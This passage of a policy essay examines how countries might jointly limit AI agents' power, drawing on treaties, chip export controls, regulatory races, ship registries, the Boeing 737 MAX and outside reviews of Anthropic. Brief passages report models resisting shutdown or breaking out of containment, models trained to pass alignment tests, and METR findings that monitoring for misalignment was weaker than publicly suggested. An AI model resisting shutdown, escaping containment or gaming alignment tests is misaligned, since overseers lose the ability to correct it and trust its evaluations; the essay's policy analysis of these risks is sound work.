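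Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards. If a country does not, the agency can bar its airlines from the United States. National inspection should also appeal to countries with leading developers, since foreign inspectors would not need to see those developers' models. A developer could not escape the rules by moving to a lax country, as shipowners sometimes do by registering their ships elsewhere, because it would lose access to every certified market.

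The fifth step deals with a common weakness of treaties. A country that punishes another for breaking a treaty usually loses trade and goodwill, so each member would rather leave the punishing to others. If certification requires members to punish violators, a member that doesn't want to do so has to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues point out that this makes the system stronger while the large markets stay in it, but that it could unravel if one of them left. In the earlier example, suppose the 22% of revenue comes from three countries that provide 12%, 6% and 4%. If the largest leaves, the remaining 10% is less than the 15% the developer loses by complying, so the developer's own government has a reason to leave too.

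The most ambitious part of the proposal is that certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. This could apply to a chair if an uncertified agent had ordered the wood. The Montreal Protocol's members gave up on restricting a similar category, products such as circuit boards that were made with controlled substances but didn't contain them. It would be even harder to tell from a chair whether AI had been used in making it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect that export controls will have to adapt. A ban on selling uncertified agents and AI services directly seems much more practical, but foreign manufacturers could still use unrestricted agents to undercut domestic manufacturers.

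Downloadable weights create the same difficulty. Customs officers cannot stop a file from crossing a border, and a business that runs it privately may never reveal which model it uses. An international standard for banks and hosting companies might work better. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the bodies on which the proposal is based, already assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of countries whose controls fall short. It could also check whether a country's banks let software open accounts without a person's approval, whatever model the software runs on.

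### Limiting the supply of chips

A government that cannot influence a foreign developer through its customers may be able to do so through its suppliers. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and the United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began to consider applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Around the end of May, Quartz (2026) reported that a loophole might have let Chinese companies obtain better chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The department said that such sales had required licences since 2023.

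A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already providing such power have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

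"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, has 15,840 units, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. That many chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about 13 months to perform the 10^25 operations at which S. 5493's pause would begin, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 in the main state laws. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies enough computing power at one site to run many agents, but too little to train the largest models quickly.

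Chip controls can reduce the competitive penalty by making a rival's products worse. In the market-share formula, if a restriction lowers a covered developer's quality by 1 and a chip shortage does the same to its rival, neither loses customers to the other. But the controls don't restrict the rival's agents. The November rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer would gain no chips by adopting a strict spending cap. Offering licences to companies from any country with the restriction would give those companies a reason to want their own country to adopt it, as Trager and colleagues suggest.

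A developer can avoid much of the shortage by publishing its model's weights. It still needs chips for training, but its customers supply the chips that run the finished model. The November rule also removed an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, though that category never covered weights anyone could download.

### The ban on bribing foreign officials

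In the 1970s more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable or illegal payments abroad, worth over $300 million in total. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials to win business. Other major exporting countries had no such law. Germany even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

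American companies complained for the next twenty years that they were losing contracts to rivals that could still pay bribes. President Clinton later cited an estimate of $30 billion a year. Such estimates may be too high, because companies that lose a contract have a reason to blame bribery instead of their own bid. But the economist James Hines found in 1995 that American business activity had fallen in countries where bribery was common, which suggests that the competitive penalty was real.

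In 1988 Congress relaxed parts of the law and asked the president to seek a common rule through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention followed in December 1997. Like the Montreal Protocol, it could take effect only when enough of the market had joined. Five of the ten largest exporting countries had to ratify it, and together they had to account for at least 60% of the ten countries' exports.

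The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires its members to make foreign bribery a crime, and they review each other's laws and prosecutions. It doesn't restrict trade or penalize a country that passes a law but doesn't enforce it. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International found active enforcement in only two of the 47 exporting countries it reviewed, the United States and Switzerland. China and India have never joined the convention.

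A government that prosecutes its own exporter may lose the country a contract, while most of the benefit goes to people abroad. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, citing national security. American prosecutors were able to take up some of the cases that other countries neglected, because the 1977 law also covers foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States. Siemens, a German company, paid American and German authorities about $1.6 billion in 2008. Here too, foreign companies' use of a large market exposed them to enforcement that the treaty had not produced.

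Companies from countries outside the convention may have taken advantage of it. In 2021, the political scientist Terrence Chapman and colleagues reported signs that companies from non-member countries operating in Vietnam bribed more after enforcement against members' companies became stricter.

The United States, the strongest enforcer, then weakened its own commitment. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new investigations under the 1977 law for 180 days, arguing that excessive enforcement made American companies less competitive. In June the department resumed enforcement under new guidelines that favoured cases in which American companies had lost business because of bribery. Congress had not changed the law. The companies' complaint from 1977 was still persuasive 27 years after the convention, largely because many of their rivals had little reason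 to fear prosecution.

### Why bribery is the closer comparison

A refrigerator with a substitute gas keeps food just as cold, so a manufacturer that has switched gains little by switching back. But a bribe gets a company something it could not get otherwise, and so do an agent's extra accounts, servers and copies. The temptation to break rules against them lasts as long as the rules do, and grows when rivals obey. Bribes and agents' permissions are also easy to hide, and much of the harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller.

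| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Foreign bribery | Power of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Gases that do nearly the same job | A better or cheaper bid | Quick human approval, for some tasks |
| Evidence of a breach | Air samples, factories, shipments | Hidden payments, informers | Bank and hosting records, permission settings |
| Who checks | National authorities and independent scientists | Each country checks its own exporters | Undecided |
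| Non-members | Lose trade | Lose nothing under the treaty | Undecided |
| Effect on companies if all comply | Modest cost | Most save money | Often a loss |

In one respect, bribery is easier to give up than powerful AI. Suppose two equal companies compete for a contract that would bring a profit of $20 million. If neither bribes, each has an even chance of winning and an expected profit of $10 million. If each pays the official $4 million in advance, the chances are still even, but each company's expected profit falls to $6 million. A ban that binds both companies therefore makes both better off. A limit on the power of AI systems usually leaves developers worse off than they would be with no limit, even if every country adopts it, so they have less reason than the exporters had to ask for a common rule and more reason to welcome its repeal.

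The bribery convention leaves each country to police its own companies and doesn't penalize countries that stay out. To avoid these weaknesses, a treaty on AI agents would probably need limits on trade with non-members, like those in the Montreal Protocol, and a way to check compliance that doesn't rely on the developer's own government.

### A draft treaty to stop large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, published it in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each could veto decisions. Its main limits apply to training.

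- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the level in S. 5493's pause and slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 needed.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing, at the site, and developers could use only techniques from an approved list.
- Smaller runs are unrestricted.
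- Nobody may add more than 10^23 operations of training to a model that existed before the treaty.

Most of the evidence that countries were complying would come from tracking chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. It would update its register of these chips at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small hidden group would be of little use to anyone cheating. Countries could also demand inspections of suspicious sites, interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their own intelligence agencies.

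Non-members would get no AI chips. If a non-member started a forbidden project, members could impose sanctions and, if those failed, take stronger measures to disrupt it. Scher and colleagues consider worldwide coverage essential. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without binding anyone else, the next developer would take perhaps two years to catch up.

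The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without asking permission. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits effective.

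The treaty would not remove the competitive penalty for complying with a power restriction. It limits how developers train new models but deliberately preserves access to existing ones, so the shop agent could run on an existing model with no spending cap. The treaty's inspectors would mostly check whether chips were training a model or running one, and Scher and colleagues say that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. A treaty on power restrictions would need different evidence, such as records from banks and hosting companies.

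The draft also acknowledges that countries cannot take back published weights. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had released many of them for download. The treaty would only prevent people from substantially improving these models. That limit is useful in a treaty about superintelligence, but it would not stop somebody from giving a bank account to a model that can already run a shop.

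Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this agreement, and propose reaching it in stages, starting with measures to build confidence. They also list its drawbacks, which include giving up the American lead, going without useful AI and risking that inspectors learn secrets. Governments might accept a treaty on agents' accounts and copies more readily, since it would not require them to stop making better models.

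### What governments and developers have said

On September 23, 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for common rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for loss of control, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Neither report mentions a limit on what an AI system may acquire.

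Both men also said their companies would slow down alone if they had to. Altman denied that OpenAI was in a race that prevented this, and said the company had slowed down before. But ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to "pace the frontier".

The US government rejected the idea. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with new global structures. President Trump had said the day before that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, and that it led China "by a lot". As long as the US government holds this position, other countries can bind the leading American developers only through their own markets, as the European Union does.

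China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology cliques that force other countries to take sides, and urged countries to promote open-source models. Other Chinese officials have spoken more directly about losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control". In September a Chinese standards body warned that AI might improve itself beyond human control, and discussed industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or broke out of containment.

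MIRI wants a treaty and chose these statements to show that one is possible, so they are not a balanced sample. They suggest that Chinese officials understand the danger. But a government loses nothing by calling for global rules while others refuse them, and China's support for downloadable models would make most power restrictions harder to enforce. Chinese officials generally want any agreement to go through the United Nations, which would give countries without frontier developers a say but could slow the negotiations.

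The United States and China have agreed on one limit to the power of AI. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That limit lost neither country's developers any customers, and agreement will be harder to reach on limits that reduce their sales.

Britain hopes to start with broad principles. In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027.

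- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first could justify a power restriction, because people can step in more easily if an agent has no spare copies or hidden money. But the wording is even broader than the Beijing statement's "unduly", and the announcement mentions no penalty for countries that stay out. The British AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards, which may be more specific, before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

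The British government wants an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes some sense because Britain's market is too small to change what foreign developers sell worldwide, but it also lets any large country delay British law by refusing to agree. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs both the United States and China to take part. The G20's most recent text on AI, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, from a September meeting in North Carolina and published by the G20 Research Group (2026), opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth rather than regulation.

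### Living with an uncovered rival

If none of this works, a country can restrict its own market and accept that some foreign developers will not comply. How much this disadvantages the developers who do comply depends mainly on how many customers the others can reach. In the market-share example, the one developer out of three that the restriction didn't cover ended up with more than half the market, but the example assumed that every customer was free to choose it. If a country enforces the restriction on every AI system sold within its borders, its developers face noncompliant competitors only abroad.

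A lead in quality also gives a country some time before its rivals catch up. If its developers are six months ahead and the restriction slows their progress to 90% of their rivals' pace, they will stay ahead for five years. If it halves their pace, they will stay ahead for one. A spending cap on customers' agents may slow research only through lost sales, whereas a ban on using agents to improve AI models could erase the lead quickly.

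Lawmakers can therefore keep the limits that cost developers little or that customers value, such as spending caps, and make the expensive ones depend on other countries adopting them too. For example, a statute could limit copying from the start but delay a limit on using agents in AI research until countries with two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity had adopted it. This threshold is modeled on the Montreal Protocol's condition for taking effect. The delay would be risky if the delayed limit were the most important one.

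A foreign developer that the rules don't cover is harder to deal with if it releases downloadable weights, because people in the home market can then get its model for free and without going through a seller. A small shop that connected an unrestricted model to its bank account would break the law, but it might do so anyway if its competitors already had. The government would then depend on banks and hosting companies to detect the violation.

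American exporters were barred from bribing foreign officials for twenty years before the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, and most of them survived competition from foreign rivals that paid bribes. AI developers who comply with limits, and their customers, may have less time to wait for a similar agreement, because a rival's AI agent that reinvests freely gains more each month.

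## Keeping the rule from being weakened or evaded

A common rule that binds every developer at first can still fail within a few years. Legislators may relax it to attract business, developers may find ways around it, and inspectors may come to depend on the companies they inspect. Developers that continue to comply then face the competitive penalty again.

### The market for company charters

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs how managers must treat shareholders. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that this choice had started a race to the bottom. Delaware relied on the fees companies paid for their charters, so it wrote its company law to please the managers who decided where to incorporate. Cary wanted Congress to set federal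 minimum standards.

A state that tightened its law could lose business. Large companies preferred to incorporate in New Jersey until 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson signed strict laws against monopolies. Companies then moved to Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's older and looser law, and they did not come back when New Jersey repealed most of the changes.

Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied to Cary in 1977. He argued that investors pay less for shares in a company whose managers can cheat them, so managers who need to raise money have a reason to choose a state whose law protects investors. On this view, competition between states improves company law.

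Winter's argument works only if the people at risk can refuse the risk. A shop owner can refuse to buy an agent that might overspend, but people harmed by copies an agent makes of itself never had a choice. Competition between governments might therefore preserve a spending cap while weakening a ban on self-copying.

### When competition between governments does no harm

In 1992 the law professor Richard Revesz challenged the same theory in environmental law. *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) restates his argument and responds to its critics. Revesz argues that states competing for factories are selling the right to locate within their borders, and that competition between sellers is usually good. He relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which each state relaxes its standard only until slightly dirtier air would harm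 residents as much as the added wages would benefit them.

For example, suppose a looser standard would attract a factory that adds $30 million a year to local wages, but its pollution would cost residents $40 million. A state that serves its residents would refuse the factory, however eagerly its neighbours compete for it. If the wind carries half the pollution into the next state, the first state's residents lose only $20 million, so their state accepts the factory even though the total harm is still $40 million.

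Revesz agrees that the second case justifies federal rules, so the dispute is over uniform federal minimum standards for pollution that stays within one state. Revesz points out that competition can make standards too strict under some conditions, and that states barred from competing on pollution could compete on taxes or other rules instead. However, a large company with market power can get a state to set a standard that is too lax. This exception is worrying for AI because the industry has only a few frontier developers.

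An AI agent can harm people anywhere, while the jobs and taxes stay near the developer. The exception Revesz allows therefore covers power restrictions that protect strangers, but mostly not those that protect only the agent's owner.

Federal rules can also fail to reduce the harm they address. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, a state's compliance depended on the quality of its own air, so states had a reason to encourage tall chimneys that sent pollution elsewhere. Revesz reports that the number of American chimneys higher than 500 feet rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985. An AI rule that capped spending per account would similarly encourage agents to open more accounts.

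Revesz was answering a 1996 article by Swire, which distinguishes a race to laxity, in which competition loosens standards, from a race to undesirability, in which the result also leaves people worse off. Swire argues that significant failures would be likely if the federal government repealed its environmental minimums. Swire and Revesz both accept that looser rules can be better, so evidence that a government has relaxed a rule does not show whether it should have.

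### How often races happen

Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, reviewed research on labour, the environment, company law and banking. For a regulatory race to occur, they argued, firms must move across borders because of differences in regulation, and governments must write their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold only rarely. Politics within each place more often produces varied rules, and where rules do converge, governments have usually copied each other or agreed to harmonise.

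This is good evidence that not every difference in rules starts a race. It may understate the problem, though, because when a government never adopts a rule for fear of losing business, as with the American states that were afraid to ban white phosphorus matches, there is no migration to measure.

Some studies do find a race to the bottom. Olney (2013) found that when countries weakened employment protection, they received more foreign investment, especially of the more mobile kinds, and that countries undercut one another's labour standards. The theoretical model in Im and McLaren's *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* gives a mixed result. In the model, trade raises incomes, and richer countries choose stricter labour standards than they would without trade, but adding more countries to the competition can lower standards at the margin.

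Standards are most likely to rise when a rule depends on where a product is sold rather than where it is made. Car makers could not avoid California's emission limits by moving their factories, because the limits applied to cars sold there, and the market was too large to give up. Other states then adopted the same limits. The limits depended on federal permission, which Congress and President Trump revoked for several of California's vehicle rules in 2025.

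States may also settle on similar, moderate rules. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) attributes this partly to companies' preference for familiar rules, the advantage of compatible rules, and states' wish to avoid federal intervention. The three American laws on frontier models, which share most of their terms, seem to fit this pattern better than a race toward weaker or stricter rules.

Between countries, AI comes closer to meeting both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions. Business can move abroad even if developers don't, because customers can switch to a foreign service. Governments also say openly that they consider competitors when they write AI rules. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

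### Ships that choose their own regulator

A merchant ship is subject to the safety and labour laws of the country where it is registered, and its owner can choose almost any country. In the 1920s American owners began moving ships to Panama, partly to avoid American labour law and partly because Prohibition stopped them from serving alcohol to passengers. Liberia opened a competing register in 1948. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than two fifths of the world's shipping by carrying capacity.

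Both conditions for a race were present. Owners could change a ship's flag with some paperwork, and the registers earned fees from every ship they attracted. Customers had little reason to object, since the flag didn't affect the oil they received. People on the coasts the ships passed bore much of the risk. In March 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil.

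European governments could not change Liberian law, but they controlled their own ports. In 1982 fourteen of their maritime authorities agreed to share the inspection of foreign ships. Inspectors board a ship to check its certificates and look more closely if something seems wrong. They can hold a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. The authorities publish each flag's record, and ships from flags with bad records face more inspections and, after repeated detentions, a ban. Registering a ship under a lax flag can therefore cost its owner money. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which want to keep their customers, have since earned places on the list of flags with good records.

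Port inspection only partly solves the problem. Inspectors had boarded the Maltese-registered tanker *Erika* repeatedly before its corroded hull broke up off Brittany in December 1999. An Italian classification society, one of the private bodies that shipowners pay to certify their vessels, had also passed it, and French courts later convicted the society over the spill. Many tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions avoid ports with strict inspections.

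Banks and hosting companies are the closest equivalent to ports for AI agents. They can check an agent's permissions regardless of which country its developer chose, as the earlier proposals for account checks would require. An agent that runs on its owner's computers and uses a lax foreign bank would escape such checks, much as those tankers do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking.

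The FAA has long delegated some of its work because it has too few engineers to inspect everything. Under the system it used for the 737 MAX, Boeing chose the employees who would act on the FAA's behalf. There were about 1,500 of them, supervised by fewer than 50 FAA staff. Early in the project, the FAA left Boeing responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91.

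Competition gave Boeing a reason to hurry and to keep pilot training short. Airbus had launched a more efficient rival, and airlines did not want to pay for simulator sessions. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed them. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who decided on training did not know about the extension and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials and agreed to pay $2.5 billion.

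The grounding cost Boeing far more than that, so a company's own interest in avoiding disaster may not be enough. Of the employees acting for the FAA who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% reported undue pressure.

American regulators had relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone does not explain the crashes. The specific failure was that the FAA could not tell when the information it was getting had become incomplete. An AI regulator that learned about internal models only from developers' summaries would have the same weakness.

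### Evaluators that compete for customers

A regulator can delegate to outside evaluators rather than to the developer, but developers may then choose the most lenient evaluator. Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, evaluators would certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

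Developers choosing an evaluator probably care less about price than about leniency. If a strict evaluation costs $2 million and delays a launch by a month, a developer that would earn $100 million in that month would be willing to pay $20 million for an evaluator that finds nothing. The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to have a government licence, which sets a minimum standard of competence, but developers can still choose among licensed evaluators.

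Developers that want customers or insurers to trust them might choose evaluators with a reputation for honesty. But auditors of all kinds have reputations to protect, and many have still favoured the clients who pay them.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the economists assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

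An AI law could copy the Gujarat system by having developers pay into a fund, the government assign evaluators at random, and a second team repeat a few tests. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because far fewer people can evaluate a frontier model than can measure smoke.

### Preemption without an equal replacement

Preemption weakens a common rule when Congress overrides stricter state laws and replaces them with weaker federal rules. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

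In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, declared that state laws against predatory lending did not apply to them. Federal rules on such loans were weaker than those of the strictest states. The office was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and banks could choose between federal and state charters, so the office, somewhat like Delaware, had an incentive to attract them with lenient rules. Economists dispute how much the 2004 decision contributed to the financial crisis. In 2010 Congress limited the office's power to override state law.

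Anthropic's Dario Amodei has defended the company's record as part of a "race to the top". In a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, printed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that a leading developer can raise standards for the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He mentions Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 and says the company wanted a stronger version. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also accepts that the draft bill could have been handled better.

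A leading company's example can spread in this way, particularly once a legislature requires others to follow it. But a standard that rests on one company's example ends when that company changes its policy. Calvin complains, for example, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

### Is the European delay a retreat?

The EU AI Act puts special duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

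*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives reasons to distrust changes that weaken safety rules. It rejects three promises behind the "Regulation Sacrifice," Abiri's term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

Abiri disputes the first promise, a lasting lead, by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country gives up its safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears. This is a strong point against deregulation, but it also means that a country that slows down alone can lose its lead within months.

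The second promise is faster innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules often help companies, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The broader evidence on whether such rules help companies (the Porter hypothesis) is less favourable, and a limit on an agent's accounts or copies is likely to cost more than a clear paperwork rule.

The third promise is greater national security. Abiri argues that if each country removes its safeguards because others might, every country becomes less safe, since the resulting cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable systems would threaten them all. Governments would then face a prisoner's dilemma like the one between two developers.

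The European Commission gave practical reasons for the delay when it proposed it in November 2025. The technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, and some countries had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. Enforcing the rules before companies knew how to comply would favour those with large legal departments and might discredit the law. The amendment also set fixed new dates and added a ban on apps that create fake nude images, which suggests that the EU was not abandoning regulation.

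This defence is reasonable, but the delay puts companies that prepared for August 2026 at a disadvantage, because they paid for compliance at least sixteen months before rivals that waited. If companies learn to expect delays, it will be sensible for them to wait next time too, and the industry will again be unready when the date arrives. Lawmakers could avoid penalising early compliance by keeping the original date for any duty whose standard was finished. The delay will look much more like a retreat if the standards are ready in 2027 and the dates move again.

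### How large a fine has to be

A developer that cares only about money will break a rule unless

p × F > g

where p is the chance that the authorities detect and punish the breach, F is the penalty and g is the gain from the breach. If the gain is $10 million and the chance of punishment is one in four, the penalty has to exceed $40 million.

Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would fine developers at least $1 million a day if they released an advanced model without taking part in federal testing, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site Legisletter. The bill has been in committee since September 2025. It would not restrict what an AI system may acquire, but its fine is a useful test case.

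Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported from a share filing in November. That is about $185 million a day, so the minimum fine is about 0.5% of revenue. A year earlier, in the quarter when Hawley introduced the bill, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, or about $15 million a day, and the same fine would have been 6.6% of it. Relative to Anthropic's revenue, the fine shrank by more than 90% in a year, although no one amended the bill.

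Suppose a developer of Anthropic's present size could raise its revenue by 5% by dropping a power restriction, and half of the extra revenue would be profit. It would gain about $4.6 million a day, so a fine of that amount for every day of the breach would cancel the gain.

| Chance of detection and punishment | Fine needed per day |
|---|---|
| Certain | $4.6 million |
| One in two | $9.2 million |
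| One in four | $18.5 million |
| One in ten | $46 million |

The minimum fine would not deter a developer even if it were certain to be caught. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose more, but a developer might reasonably expect a fine of less than eighteen times the minimum. The power to stop the developer from selling the model would probably deter it more.

The date a fine starts from also matters. If the authorities find the breach after 200 days and count only from then, a developer that takes ten days to comply pays $10 million and keeps about $920 million. A penalty should therefore cover the whole period of the breach and at least take back the profit.

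Fines based on revenue rise as a company grows. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, while the gain from the breach would be about $1.7 billion over a year. A fine of that size would deter the breach only if the chance of punishment were above 80%.

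Raising the chance of detection is often more practical than raising the fine, because a company cannot pay more than it has and judges hesitate to bankrupt one for a breach that hurt nobody. If a bank, a hosting company and an evaluator each independently have a one-in-four chance of noticing a breach, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. The chance may stay close to one in four if all three rely on the developer's own records.

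### What outsiders could confirm about Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had more access to Anthropic than most outsiders. Its work gives some idea of how small p might be when the question is whether a model is safe.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public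 evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the models or the company's records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing.

METR had much better access for its next assessment. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But the public learned less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other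 developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and it means that competition makes it harder for outsiders to verify the limits meant to restrain it.

The redactions mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of the company's August report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two, but its readers could not tell how close it was to the threshold. The private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the acceleration exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the July models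 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Developers can also miss their own problems. In a reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger notes that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies report alignment test results, but training may have taught their models to do well on those tests.

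Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them, which Gyges says would disqualify an accountant. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

The last objection is the hardest to answer. Despite those ties, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May, finding that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But METR could not compel Anthropic to act on the criticism. A statute could fix this by giving evaluators a right of access that the developer cannot revoke, and by letting them send redacted evidence to a regulator.

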